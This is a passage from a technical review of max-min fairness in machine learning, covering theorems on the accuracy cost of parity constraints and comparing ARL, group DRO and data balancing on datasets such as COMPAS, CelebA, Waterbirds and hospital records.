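Demographic parity can force errors even when perfect prediction is possible. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier approves both groups at the same rate, then

error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ difference between the groups' base rates.

A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. Suppose 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 would repay a loan, and the lender approves the same share p of each group. If p is below 30%, the lender must wrongly refuse at least 30% − p of group 1. If p is above 10%, it must wrongly approve at least p − 10% of group 2. These minimum error rates add up to 20% for any p between the two base rates, and the total is larger outside that range. The two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least 20%, so at least one group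 has an error rate of 10% or more.

The designer can still choose who bears the errors:

| Approval rate | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Overall error if group 1 is 90% of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

The most accurate predictor that satisfies parity makes all its errors on the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can therefore stay low while error on a minority group is high. Max-min fairness would select the perfect predictor, which makes no errors in either group.

 

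*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* derives the form of the most accurate classifier under parity constraints. For demographic parity, this classifier adds a correction to the true probability of each label, based on how likely the record is to belong to each group, and picks the label with the highest total. It loses accuracy wherever the correction makes it pick a less probable label.

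Not every kind of parity has this effect. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that equal accuracy doesn't exclude the perfect predictor, even when base rates differ. Equal accuracy becomes expensive when one group is harder to predict, which is the subject of a theorem by Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*. Let r be the error rate outside a group divided by the error rate inside it, so that r = 1 means equality. If r is at most 1, then

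overall error ≥ r × irreducible error of the group.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and has an irreducible error of 20%, while the best error for everyone else is 5%. The most accurate classifier has an overall error of 6.5%. No classifier can bring the group's error below 20%, so equal error across groups requires an overall error of at least 20%, and the 6.5% classifier is already max-min fair. Than proves the same bound for a restricted model class, replacing the irreducible error with the lowest error that any model in the class achieves for the group. Both theorems concern the ratio between groups, and neither implies that max-min fairness reduces accuracy.

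### Limits from finite data

Than also considers problems where a perfect classifier exists but the learner sees only a finite sample. He proves that, for any learning method, some such problem gives an expected ratio of at least 1/4. In this theorem, the ratio's denominator can't fall below a chosen floor c, which prevents division by numbers close to zero.

Contrary to Than's interpretation, the lower bound of 1/4 doesn't prove that finite data makes disparity unavoidable, because it allows a ratio of 1, which means equality. Random guessing, for example, has an error of 50% in both groups and, when c is at most 0.5, a ratio of exactly 1.

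A corollary is that the worst-case overall error is at least c/4 times the share of people outside the group. Than concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. But c affects only how the ratio is calculated and doesn't restrict the learner, so the bound applies equally to ordinary average-loss training. The bound reflects the familiar fact that no method learns every possible pattern from a finite sample.

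Fallah and colleagues give a more informative account for linear regression with two groups, where fairness means a small gap in squared error between the groups. The designer chooses a weight for each group and looks for the model with the lowest weighted error. A model estimated from limited data has a higher weighted error than the ideal model, partly because noise in the outcomes makes the coefficients uncertain. If the designer must also estimate how the features are distributed, the error rises further, by an amount that grows with the difference between the two groups' true coefficients. In the worst case, no method improves on weighted least squares by more than a constant factor.

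The extra error can fall unevenly on the two groups, and one group's error may even rise while the other's falls. When the groups differ greatly, the best plan is to collect similar amounts of data from both, even if the designer cares more about one.

This loss of accuracy is not specific to fairness, since average-loss training is also one choice of weights. In a balanced problem, the max-min solution corresponds to another. Fallah and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for all weights at once and shrinks with the inverse square roots of the group sizes. Although they study the trade-off between accuracy and the gap, this bound is relevant to max-min training, which has to find its weights from the data.

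### The mix of people in the test data

Overall accuracy depends on each group's share of the test data. In the earlier example, where the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, the 95/75 classifier is much more accurate overall than the 88/80 classifier. With equal numbers from both groups, it leads by only 85% to 84%. If that group made up more than about 58% of the test data, the 88/80 classifier would be more accurate overall.

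Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, prove a general version of this for models with equal losses in two groups. They assume that each group's loss stays the same and only the mix changes. Requiring equal losses then lowers overall performance if the majority's share of the test population is at least

(minority loss − equal loss) / (minority loss − majority loss),

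where the minority and majority losses are those of the average-loss model. If that model has errors of 5% and 25%, and the equal-loss model has 20% for both groups, the threshold is (25 − 20) / (25 − 5), or 25%. The equal-loss model is more accurate overall only where the original majority makes up less than a quarter of the population. A 70/70 classifier is less accurate for every mix.

The theorem is about parity of losses, but it covers max-min solutions that equalise them. Max-min training also guards against the worst possible mix of groups, which is why Mohri and colleagues proposed it for federated learning. Measuring its loss of accuracy on data with the same mix as the training set favours average-loss training, because that method minimises the loss for that mix.

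Maity and colleagues tested the effect of the mix of groups on COMPAS, with four groups defined by sex and by whether a defendant was white. They trained one classifier with a tight equalized-odds constraint and another with a loose one. On test data with the original mix, the tightly constrained classifier was less accurate (66.0% versus 66.8%). On test data with equal numbers from each group, it was more accurate (65.2% versus 63.4%). These differences are small. The figures are averages over 100 random splits, and accuracy typically varied by about one point between splits.

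## How much accuracy is lost on the standard fairness datasets?

Published results for overall accuracy range from a gain of less than one point to a loss of 26 points. Most of them come from four public datasets:

- Adult: US census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- LSAC, also called Law School: records of US law students, used to predict who passes the bar exam.
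- COMPAS: criminal records from Broward County, Florida, used to predict who is arrested again within two years.
- CelebA: 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels that a classifier can learn to predict.

Three studies compared ARL and DRO with average-loss training on these datasets and came to different conclusions. They also differed in design.

| | Lahoti and colleagues (2020) | Chai and colleagues (2022) | Wang and colleagues (2024) |
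|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | AUC, overall and worst group | Overall accuracy and two parity gaps | Accuracy and F1, overall and worst group |
| Network | Two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units | ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network | 64 and 32 units for tables, ResNet-18 for images |
| Data and repeats | 70% training, 30% test; ten runs | 50% training, 10% validation, 40% test; five random splits | Ten runs |
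| Choice of settings | Highest overall AUC in cross-validation | Binary search, as in the original DRO paper | The training pass whose average loss is closest to that of average-loss training |

These networks are old or very small by current standards, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The differences between methods within each study are a better measure of how much accuracy is lost with max-min training.

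### Small gains in the first ARL tests

Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the training data and used them only to sort the test examples into four groups: white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They gave the baseline networks extra hidden units to make up for ARL's second model. The table shows results for both ways they tuned DRO.

| Dataset and measure | Average loss | ARL | DRO, original tuning | DRO, tuned for AUC |
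|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, overall AUC | 0.898 | 0.907 | 0.874 | 0.899 |
| Adult, worst group | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.843 | 0.869 |
| LSAC, overall AUC | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.662 | 0.709 |
| LSAC, worst group | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| COMPAS, overall AUC | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.619 | 0.699 |
| COMPAS, worst group | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.572 | 0.616 |

ARL raised both measures on Adult and LSAC and lowered both on COMPAS. The worst-group result fell by 1.6 points on COMPAS, more than it rose on Adult (1.4 points) or LSAC (0.8). The paper counts the two gains as improvements but describes the drop as no notable difference.

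The gain on Adult came almost entirely from Black women. Under average-loss training, their mean AUC was 0.875, but it varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.024. White men had a steady 0.879. The mean worst-group AUC was 0.867, lower than either group's mean, because Black women did much worse than usual in some runs. ARL raised Black women's AUC to 0.942, which left white men as the group with the lowest AUC at 0.881, up only 0.002.

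This is a real benefit if it holds up, but the evidence is limited. The ten runs differ only in the network's starting parameters, so the reported variation leaves out the effect of how the data happened to be split into training and test sets. That effect matters most for Black women, the smallest group.

DRO did much worse. With its original tuning, it lowered both overall and worst-group AUC on every dataset. A conference reviewer of the paper by Lahoti and colleagues noticed this and asked for a dataset on which DRO does help, perhaps one with few outliers.

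The same paper includes a version of ARL whose adversary receives only race and sex. This version is the closest to max-min fairness for known groups, although its objective still contains the ordinary mean loss. Its overall and worst-group AUC were 0.900 and 0.875 on Adult, 0.820 and 0.799 on LSAC, and 0.747 and 0.675 on COMPAS. Worst-group AUC was higher than with average-loss training on all three datasets, but on COMPAS the gain was only 0.001, and overall AUC fell by the same amount. When the adversary also received the true label, worst-group AUC rose further on Adult, to 0.882, and on LSAC, to 0.801.

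Fixed weights that make all groups count equally worked less well. On LSAC, they lowered overall AUC from 0.813 to 0.794 and worst-group AUC from 0.790 to 0.772. On COMPAS, they raised worst-group AUC to 0.679 and lowered overall AUC by 0.4 points. Small groups are not always the ones that need more weight, a problem Sagawa and colleagues also found with fixed weights on MultiNLI.

### Large losses on photographs

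Chai and colleagues found that both methods lost accuracy on every task. They replaced Adult with New Adult, a reconstruction of 49,531 census records that gives each person's exact income, and kept the $50,000 threshold. On CelebA, they trained one classifier to predict whether a face is labelled attractive and another to predict gender.

| Task | Average loss | ARL | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 64.1% | 63.2% | 62.7% |
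| New Adult | 85.4% | 83.4% | 82.6% |
| CelebA, attractiveness | 81.7% | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| CelebA, gender | 90.4% | 84.3% | 74.5% |

The paper does not report worst-group accuracy, but it cannot be higher than the overall accuracy, which the tables give. In gender classification, where the groups were age groups, DRO's accuracy on the worst group was therefore at most 74.5%. DRO can only have helped the worst-off group if average-loss training was less than 74.5% accurate on one age group, at least 16 points below its overall accuracy. That is possible, but it would be a very large disparity. For ARL to have helped, the gap would only have to be about six points.

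The paper also reports that neither method notably improved fairness, measured as the gaps between groups, but its equalized-odds figures are more favourable than that. On COMPAS, the equalized-odds gap between Black and white defendants fell from 38.3% to 29.5% with ARL and to 30.4% with DRO. It also fell with both methods in the other five combinations of task and protected attribute, often by less than the variation between repeats. Differences in the rate of positive predictions, which demographic parity forbids, changed by less than two points in every case.

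The paper's own method trains a network on the softened predictions of a larger "teacher" network. It lost at most 1.2 points of accuracy on any task and narrowed the equalized-odds gaps further than ARL or DRO did.

The 84.4% accuracy that these tables report for the teacher on COMPAS is hard to believe, because its student reaches about 63% and networks in other studies reach about 67%. Chai and colleagues deliberately overfitted the teacher, so the figure may be accuracy on the training data. If so, that error doesn't affect the comparison of ARL and DRO with average-loss training, which doesn't involve the teacher, but it would be a reason to treat the other figures with some care.

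### Almost no change with ARL

Wang and colleagues found that ARL was nearly indistinguishable from average-loss training. They also tested their own method, VFair, which reduces the variation in losses between examples while keeping the mean loss low. Each cell in the table gives overall performance followed by worst-group performance, in percent.

| Dataset and measure | Average loss | ARL | DRO | VFair |
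|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy | 84.7 / 80.2 | 84.6 / 80.1 | 74.4 / 69.8 | 84.7 / 80.4 |
| Law School, accuracy | 85.6 / 74.5 | 85.3 / 74.8 | 59.8 / 52.3 | 85.4 / 75.3 |
| COMPAS, accuracy | 66.7 / 63.2 | 66.7 / 63.3 | – | 66.8 / 63.9 |
| CelebA, accuracy | 92.8 / 89.8 | 93.3 / 89.8 | 84.0 / 82.2 | 93.4 / 91.1 |
| Adult, F1 | 75.0 / 72.2 | 74.9 / 71.9 | 36.3 / 16.1 | 76.0 / 72.7 |
| CelebA, F1 | 91.4 / 70.2 | 91.6 / 70.4 | 77.5 / 74.3 | 91.9 / 75.7 |

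The table leaves out DRO's accuracy on COMPAS because the published figures repeat the squared errors from another table in the paper.

ARL's accuracy was within half a point of average-loss training overall and within 0.3 points for the worst group. It therefore lost almost no accuracy, but the worst group gained nothing either. VFair's worst-group gains on Adult, Law School and COMPAS were also too small to distinguish from chance. Its gains on CelebA were larger, especially in F1.

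DRO was erratic as well as inaccurate. On Adult, its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of almost ten points between runs.

Whether DRO helped the worst-off group on CelebA depends on the measure. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.2%, but worst-group F1 rose from 70.2% to 74.3%. F1 is

2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives),

so it ignores people whom the classifier correctly labels negative. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, of whom 50 are positive. A classifier that finds 30 of them and raises five false alarms makes 25 errors, which gives an accuracy of 97.5% and an F1 of 71%. One that finds 45 and raises 25 false alarms makes 30 errors. Its accuracy is lower, at 97.0%, but its F1 is 75%. The worst group by F1 may also be a different group from the worst by accuracy.

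On CelebA, DRO passed the max-min test when measured by F1 but not by accuracy. It raised the worst group's F1 by 4.1 points and lowered overall F1 by 13.9 points.

Wang and colleagues also ran the max-min method from *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, which uses the real group labels. This is a more direct test of how much max-min fairness for sex and race reduces accuracy, since ARL infers which people to protect and DRO protects any large enough set of people.

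| Dataset | Change in overall accuracy | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | +0.7 points | +1.0 points |
| Law School | −2.9 points | +0.2 points |
| COMPAS | −0.3 points | +0.7 points |

Compared with average-loss training, max-min training slightly improved accuracy for the worst-off group on Adult and COMPAS, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Law School looks like the case described earlier, in which max-min training gives up a lot of accuracy for a tiny improvement. The worst-off group's accuracy there rose by 0.2 points, which may be due to chance, because under average-loss training it varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

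A simpler method that penalised the minority group's losses did worse than average-loss training on all three datasets, both overall and for the worst group. On COMPAS, its overall accuracy was 53.5%.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in several ways, and none of them varied one factor at a time. Their results still make some explanations more likely than others.

One likely cause is the difference between AUC and accuracy. On Adult, ARL gave high earners a weight of about 4 and most other people a weight of about 1. Suppose a person with certain features has a probability p of being a high earner. A flexible network trained with these weights will predict

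4p / (4p + 1 − p).

For p = 0.3, the prediction is 0.63, so a classifier with a threshold of 50% labels this person a high earner, which is wrong for 70% of such people. The same happens to everyone whose true probability is between 20% and 50%. Accuracy falls, but the formula keeps people in the same order, so AUC doesn't change. ARL could therefore gain AUC and lose accuracy on the same data. Lahoti and colleagues do not report accuracy, so we can't tell whether this happened in their experiments. If it did, lowering the weight on positive predictions afterwards or choosing a higher threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

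The tuning rule also has a large effect, because selecting settings for overall performance naturally makes a method's accuracy loss look smaller. With the original procedure, DRO lost 2.4 points of overall AUC on Adult, 15.1 on LSAC and 12.9 on COMPAS. With η tuned for overall AUC, the loss disappeared on Adult and shrank to 10.4 points on LSAC and 4.9 on COMPAS.

Wang and colleagues take each method's network from the point in training where its average loss is closest to that of a network fully trained to minimize average loss. If ARL's average loss rises late in training, this rule picks a network from before the rise. The ARL networks chosen this way agreed with average-loss training on 97% of predictions for Adult, 96% for Law School and 95% for CelebA. The selection rule is probably the main reason the study finds no drop in accuracy. The study shows that one can stop ARL at a point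 where accuracy hasn't dropped, but the worst-off group had gained almost nothing by then.

Network size is a weaker explanation. Chai and colleagues used a far larger network than the first ARL tests did, but the 2024 study appears to have used the same type of network on CelebA and found no loss from ARL. In gender classification, switching to a 152-layer network still left losses of 12.2 points for DRO and 5.1 for ARL. Theory doesn't support the size explanation either, since reweighting tends to have little effect once a network fits its training data almost perfectly.

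The amount of training data could explain some of the difference on COMPAS. Chai and colleagues kept only the 6,150 Black and white defendants and trained on half of them, about 3,100 people, while the first ARL tests used about 5,000 for training. But Chai and colleagues' largest losses were on CelebA, where half the data is about 100,000 photographs, so a shortage of examples can't explain the losses in general.

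The accuracy loss also depends on which label is predicted. With the same photographs, network and tuning, DRO lost 5 points when predicting attractiveness and 16 when predicting gender, so a single figure for the accuracy loss on CelebA would mean little.

### COMPAS and attempts to check ARL

A reviewer of Lahoti and colleagues' paper was troubled by ARL's poor result on COMPAS. Prior criminal records and arrests are known to be racially biased, so one would expect them to carry information about race. If an adversary can't identify race even there, the reviewer argued, the method may miss the protected groups that matter in many other applications. The concern is fair, and it applies beyond COMPAS, since race was hardly identifiable on Adult or LSAC either.

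Lahoti and colleagues offer two explanations in the published paper. The signals of race in the data are probably too weak to predict it well, and the labels are noisy, so the adversary may give mislabelled people more weight.

Comparing versions of ARL with different inputs hints at which explanation matters more. On COMPAS, ARL reached a worst-group AUC of 0.681 when the adversary's inputs were only race, sex and the true label. When the other features were added, the AUC fell to 0.673, about the same as with average-loss training. Both adversaries had race and sex as inputs, so weak signals of race can't explain the fall. Extra features let an adversary single out small sets of people, including mislabelled ones, which fits the second explanation. But the difference is only 0.008 and could be chance.

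*Reproducibility Project*, by TomFrederik, re-implements ARL in PyTorch, a different framework from the original. It repeats the search for the best settings on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, and extends ARL to EMNIST, a set of images of handwritten characters. Its public code includes the original paper's scores for comparison, along with logs and a notebook for rerunning the tests. The project's description gives no scores or conclusion about whether the original results held, so it shows that others can run the experiment but does not confirm the result.

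Later comparisons by other teams are more informative. In the 2024 tests, ARL did not improve worst-group accuracy, and on the insurance data that Luo and colleagues used in 2025, its worst-group AUC was below 50%.

A broader comparison is more favourable to training without group labels. Northeastern University researchers tested 14 classifiers on four datasets. ARL and DRO were the only two fairness methods that did not use protected attributes. According to the researchers' summary, one of the two, which is not named, performed consistently well on accuracy, stability and the gap between the sexes. The best method varied with the dataset.

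This is also weak evidence about max-min fairness, because the study measured a gap between groups rather than worst-group performance. The gap is the average of the signed differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. If women's true positive rate is ten points higher than men's and their false positive rate ten points lower, the differences cancel and the gap is zero, even though the classifier works much better for women.

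### Trade-off curves for known groups

Diana and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost as a designer asks for more protection for the worst-off group, which a single score per method can't show. They set a ceiling on the largest group error, trained the most accurate model they could find below it, and repeated this for different ceilings. The highest useful ceiling is the worst-group error of the most accurate model, and the lowest is the max-min value.

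The data covered 45,211 phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell term deposits, with people grouped by occupation. The curve for log-loss was smooth and convex, so each equal improvement for the worst group raised overall log-loss by more than the one before. The curve for classification errors had a similar shape, as did the curve in the invented example with the shared setting t.

One experiment on COMPAS compared max-min fairness with equal error rates, using 4,904 records and protecting groups defined by race and by sex at the same time. The max-min model had group error rates between about 29.5% and 32.5%. The model trained for equal error rates had rates of 38% to 39% in every group, so its highest group error rate was about six points above that of the max-min model. Both models used the same type of linear classifier, so their results are reasonably comparable.

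Another curve shows how much the choice of error matters. When a model predicts arrests, a false positive may contribute to someone being wrongly jailed, so a designer might want to limit the highest false positive rate of any group. For the most accurate model on COMPAS, that rate was about 37%.

| Highest false positive rate allowed in any group | Overall error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 0% | 44% |

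Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to zero lowers overall accuracy by five percentage points. A strict max-min objective would still require this cut, because a classifier can always reach zero by predicting that nobody will be arrested again. Diana and colleagues therefore consider the exact max-min solution uninteresting for this measure and focus on intermediate values.

These trade-off figures come from the training data, so the accuracy loss on new people could be larger. In a separate test, Diana and colleagues held back a quarter of a dataset of 50,790 internet connections, grouped by network protocol. The largest group error was 0.22% in training and 0.29% on the held-back connections. The increase is small in absolute terms, but the dataset is much larger than COMPAS and the task much easier, so the test is weak evidence that error would rise as little for small groups of defendants.

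## Do max-min methods help in medical data and large image models?

Max-min training has rarely helped the worst-off demographic group in medical data. On two well-known photo datasets, it raised worst-group accuracy by 28 and 41 points, although simpler methods later came close. Networks learn to rely on a misleading clue in those photos, while the errors of clinical models seem to have mostly other causes.

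### Hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested DRO on five prediction tasks from three databases:

- Stanford hospital records of 212,140 patients, with three outcomes to predict at admission: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days.
- MIMIC-III, records of 21,139 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, with death in hospital to predict from the first 48 hours of care.
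- eICU, records of 30,680 patients in intensive-care units across the United States, with the same outcome.

They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, by sex, or by age, one attribute at a time. The baseline was training one model to minimize average loss across all patients. The alternatives were training a separate model for each group, sampling equally from every group, choosing the final model by the worst group's loss or AUC, and using one of five versions of group DRO.

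The five versions of DRO differ in how they decide which group is worst off, because raw losses are hard to compare across groups. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, against 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave every patient the average risk for their age group would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.037 in the younger group and 0.170 in the older one. An adversary that compares raw losses will therefore tend to give the most weight to the oldest patients. It will also tend to give little weight to those aged 18 to 29, whose loss is small because few of them die, even though the baseline model ranked patients by risk equally poorly in this group and the oldest (an AUC of 0.73 in both). One version corrects for how common the outcome is in each group, another sets the weights by AUC, two adjust for group size, and the last uses raw losses.

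DRO beat average-loss training in very few cases:

| Task | Where DRO did better |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital (Stanford) | Slightly more accurate risk estimates for patients aged 75 to 89 |
| Long stay (Stanford) | More accurate risk estimates overall in some versions, but no lower loss |
| Readmission (Stanford) | Nowhere |
| Death in hospital (both intensive-care databases) | Nowhere |

When patients were grouped by age, DRO made the Stanford predictions of death worse, particularly for younger patients. Predictions worsened most when DRO set weights by AUC and least when it corrected for death rates. Equal sampling, separate models and worst-group selection usually did better than DRO, but they also seldom beat the baseline.

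Two features of the study weaken this negative result. About 170 of the Stanford patients aged 18 to 29 died, and only about 40 of those deaths were in the test set, so the 95% confidence interval for the group's AUC was wide, from 0.64 to 0.80. The study could easily have missed an improvement of a few points. Pfohl and colleagues also trained the DRO models with the network size, learning rate and dropout (a form of regularisation) that had worked best for average-loss training. They did try several rules for stopping DRO early, but tuning its regularisation separately would have made the comparison fairer.

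Still, this result is what we would expect from Singh and colleagues' theorem. The Stanford networks were flexible and received race, ethnicity, sex and age as inputs, so average-loss training could already fit each group separately. The results for the separate models are also consistent with the theorem. Training on only one group removes any need to balance its accuracy against another group's, yet these models rarely did better than the shared one. They had fewer patients to learn from, though, which may have hidden some benefit.

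Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a group may require data from more patients in that group, or additional features that make the outcome less noisy. They add that their results don't show that minimizing average loss is enough to produce an equitable model.

### Scans and the choice of the final model

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found a similar result for chest X-rays in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They trained networks on two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, to detect a fracture, a collapsed lung or the absence of any disease, and compared each method with balanced training, which samples equally from every group. Neither group DRO nor ARL significantly improved worst-group performance over balanced training, and neither did JTT (Just Train Twice), which trains a second network with extra weight on the first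 one's mistakes. ARL and JTT seemed to do worse than balanced training, and their risk estimates were less accurate.

Wrong labels may be part of the reason. Software extracts the labels from radiologists' written reports. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues cite checks of this software against radiologists' own labels, in which its F1 for "no finding" was 54.3% on MIMIC-CXR and 76.9% on CheXpert. Many of the examples that ARL and JTT emphasise are therefore probably mislabelled.

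*MEDFAIR* (2022) extended the comparison to ten medical imaging datasets and eleven algorithms, including average-loss training and group DRO. No algorithm was significantly fairer than average-loss training. How the final model was chosen had a clearer effect, and choosing it by worst-group performance helped.

Training produces many candidate networks, one for each combination of settings and stopping point, so the rule for choosing among them can matter. Suppose one network has an overall AUC of 0.850 and a worst-group AUC of 0.76, while another has 0.848 and 0.79. Selecting by worst-group AUC instead of overall AUC changes the choice from the first to the second. This is itself a max-min method, applied to finished networks. It requires group labels only for the validation data, and developers can see how much overall performance they give up.

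In the Stanford predictions of death, selecting models by worst-group AUC raised overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not improve the worst group's AUC. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They found that selecting models by accuracy on the worst-predicted class worked surprisingly well, which suggests an option for developers without any group labels. They also found that higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

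### Both kinds of adversary on the same scans

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, compared group DRO with an attribute-predicting adversary on the same two datasets. One has 3,300 retinal scans labeled for glaucoma, and the other has 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR labeled for three conditions.

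Their own method adds a penalty to ordinary training. In each batch of images, it finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average predicted risk, and penalises the network when those patients score below healthy ones. It also finds the group whose healthy patients have the highest average predicted risk, and penalises the network when those patients score above sick ones. The penalty concentrates on the worst-ranked patients in those groups. Although the method's name refers to equalized odds, making predictions worse for the other groups doesn't reduce the penalty.

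The main measure is a disparity score for true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR):

1 − ½ × (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR).

A score of 0 means equal rates in all groups. The table shows the score averaged across age, race and sex, and the change in overall AUC relative to average-loss training.

| Method | Retina, AUC change | Retina, disparity | X-rays, AUC change | X-rays, disparity |
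|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | – | 0.354 | – | 0.254 |
| Group DRO | −0.011 | 0.323 | −0.008 | 0.163 |
| Attribute-predicting adversary | −0.008 | 0.290 | −0.010 | 0.154 |
| JTT | −0.061 | 0.273 | −0.015 | 0.156 |
| Worst-group penalty | −0.006 | 0.226 | −0.007 | 0.127 |

Group DRO and the attribute-predicting adversary both reduced disparities and lost about one point of AUC. The adversary's disparity scores were slightly lower than group DRO's, as expected from a method that aims at parity, but the differences are small compared with the standard errors. The new penalty had the lowest disparity scores on both datasets. Its AUC advantage over group DRO and the adversary is too small to mean much.

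These scores can't show whether the worst-served group gained, because they would also improve if the better-served groups just did worse. Kurian and colleagues report overall AUC but not the AUC of the worst-served group, so their results are evidence about parity and the loss of overall performance.

### When reweighting does harm

A simpler method than any adversary is to fix the weights before training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a popular version in which each example receives the weight

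(share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both.

These weights make the label equally common in every group of the reweighted data. Suppose a disease affects 13.5% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population, and 10% of everyone else. Overall prevalence is then 10.7%, so each sick person in the smaller group gets a weight of 10.7 / 13.5, or 0.79. Each sick person in the larger group gets 1.07. The classifier therefore learns to predict less disease in the smaller group, even though the disease is more common there.

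Ionescu and colleagues simulated this situation 3,000 times. With logistic regression, the share of sick people the classifier missed in the smaller group rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The gap between the groups' miss rates shrank, but about three-quarters of that narrowing came from the increase in the smaller group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement. Five other types of classifier, including a neural network, showed the same pattern.

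The size of the harm depended on two properties of the data:

- Prevalence: when the disease was equally common in both groups, the weights had almost no effect.
- Group size: when the group with more disease was the majority, its share of missed cases rose by only 2.0 points. The overall prevalence is then close to the majority's own, so the weights change its predictions less.

The labels in the simulation were accurate. If doctors test one group less often, that group's recorded prevalence may be too low, and the same weights could correct some of that error. For example, Ionescu and colleagues note that people in racial and ethnic minority groups are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression.

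These weights are designed for parity, so the result doesn't carry over directly to max-min training. When the groups are purely demographic, group DRO gives everyone in a group the same weight, so the balance of sick and healthy people within the group doesn't change. A group with more disease and a higher loss would get more weight, not less.

### Photographs with a misleading clue

Group DRO's best-known successes are on photographs. Sagawa and colleagues created the Waterbirds benchmark by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set appear on land, so a network can get most answers right by looking at the background. In their second benchmark, the network has to decide whether a person in a CelebA photograph is blond. In the training data, 24% of women but only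 2% of men are blond, so sex is a misleading clue.

Both benchmarks have four groups, one for each combination of label and clue. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new photographs.

| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
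| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. On CelebA, group DRO helped only with this penalty or with early stopping. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points even under standard training, although the paper's text reports no improvement there. Group DRO lowered overall accuracy by at most 2.8 points compared with average-loss training under the same settings.

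The last two rows exaggerate the advantage of group DRO, because strong regularisation made average-loss training much worse. A network that cannot fit every training example loses little average accuracy by ignoring 56 birds out of 4,795. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation for each method, average-loss training reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%, and fixed weights that counted all four groups equally reached 88.0% and 83.3%. Group DRO's overall accuracy was 3.5 points lower than that of average-loss training on Waterbirds and 2.0 points lower on CelebA.

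Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried an even simpler method, discarding examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this left 224 of the 4,795 training images. They also tested sampling equally from every group, and added two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must label as toxic or not. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

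| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Discarding examples | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Equal sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Both balancing methods came close to group DRO on three of the four datasets, but on MultiNLI group DRO led by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are a useful clue for only a small share of the sentence pairs. Removing that clue brings little benefit, while balancing by discarding examples leaves only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs.

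Average-loss training also did far better than in the earlier experiments, with 85.5% on Waterbirds instead of 63.7%. Both studies used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, but Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings, including learning rate and batch size. The wider search is probably the main reason for the difference, which suggests that much of group DRO's original lead came from poor tuning of average-loss training.

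The selection rule again had a large effect. Averaged over the four datasets, choosing models by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for average-loss training and by 14.9 points for group DRO. The two methods differed by an average of only 7.0 points.

Discarding examples also depends less on regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, it lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy on average, whereas group DRO lost 10.3. This is consistent with the finding by Zhai and colleagues that weighting examples stops having an effect once a network fits its training data. Discarding examples still has an effect then because it changes the data that the network fits.

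### Pretrained models

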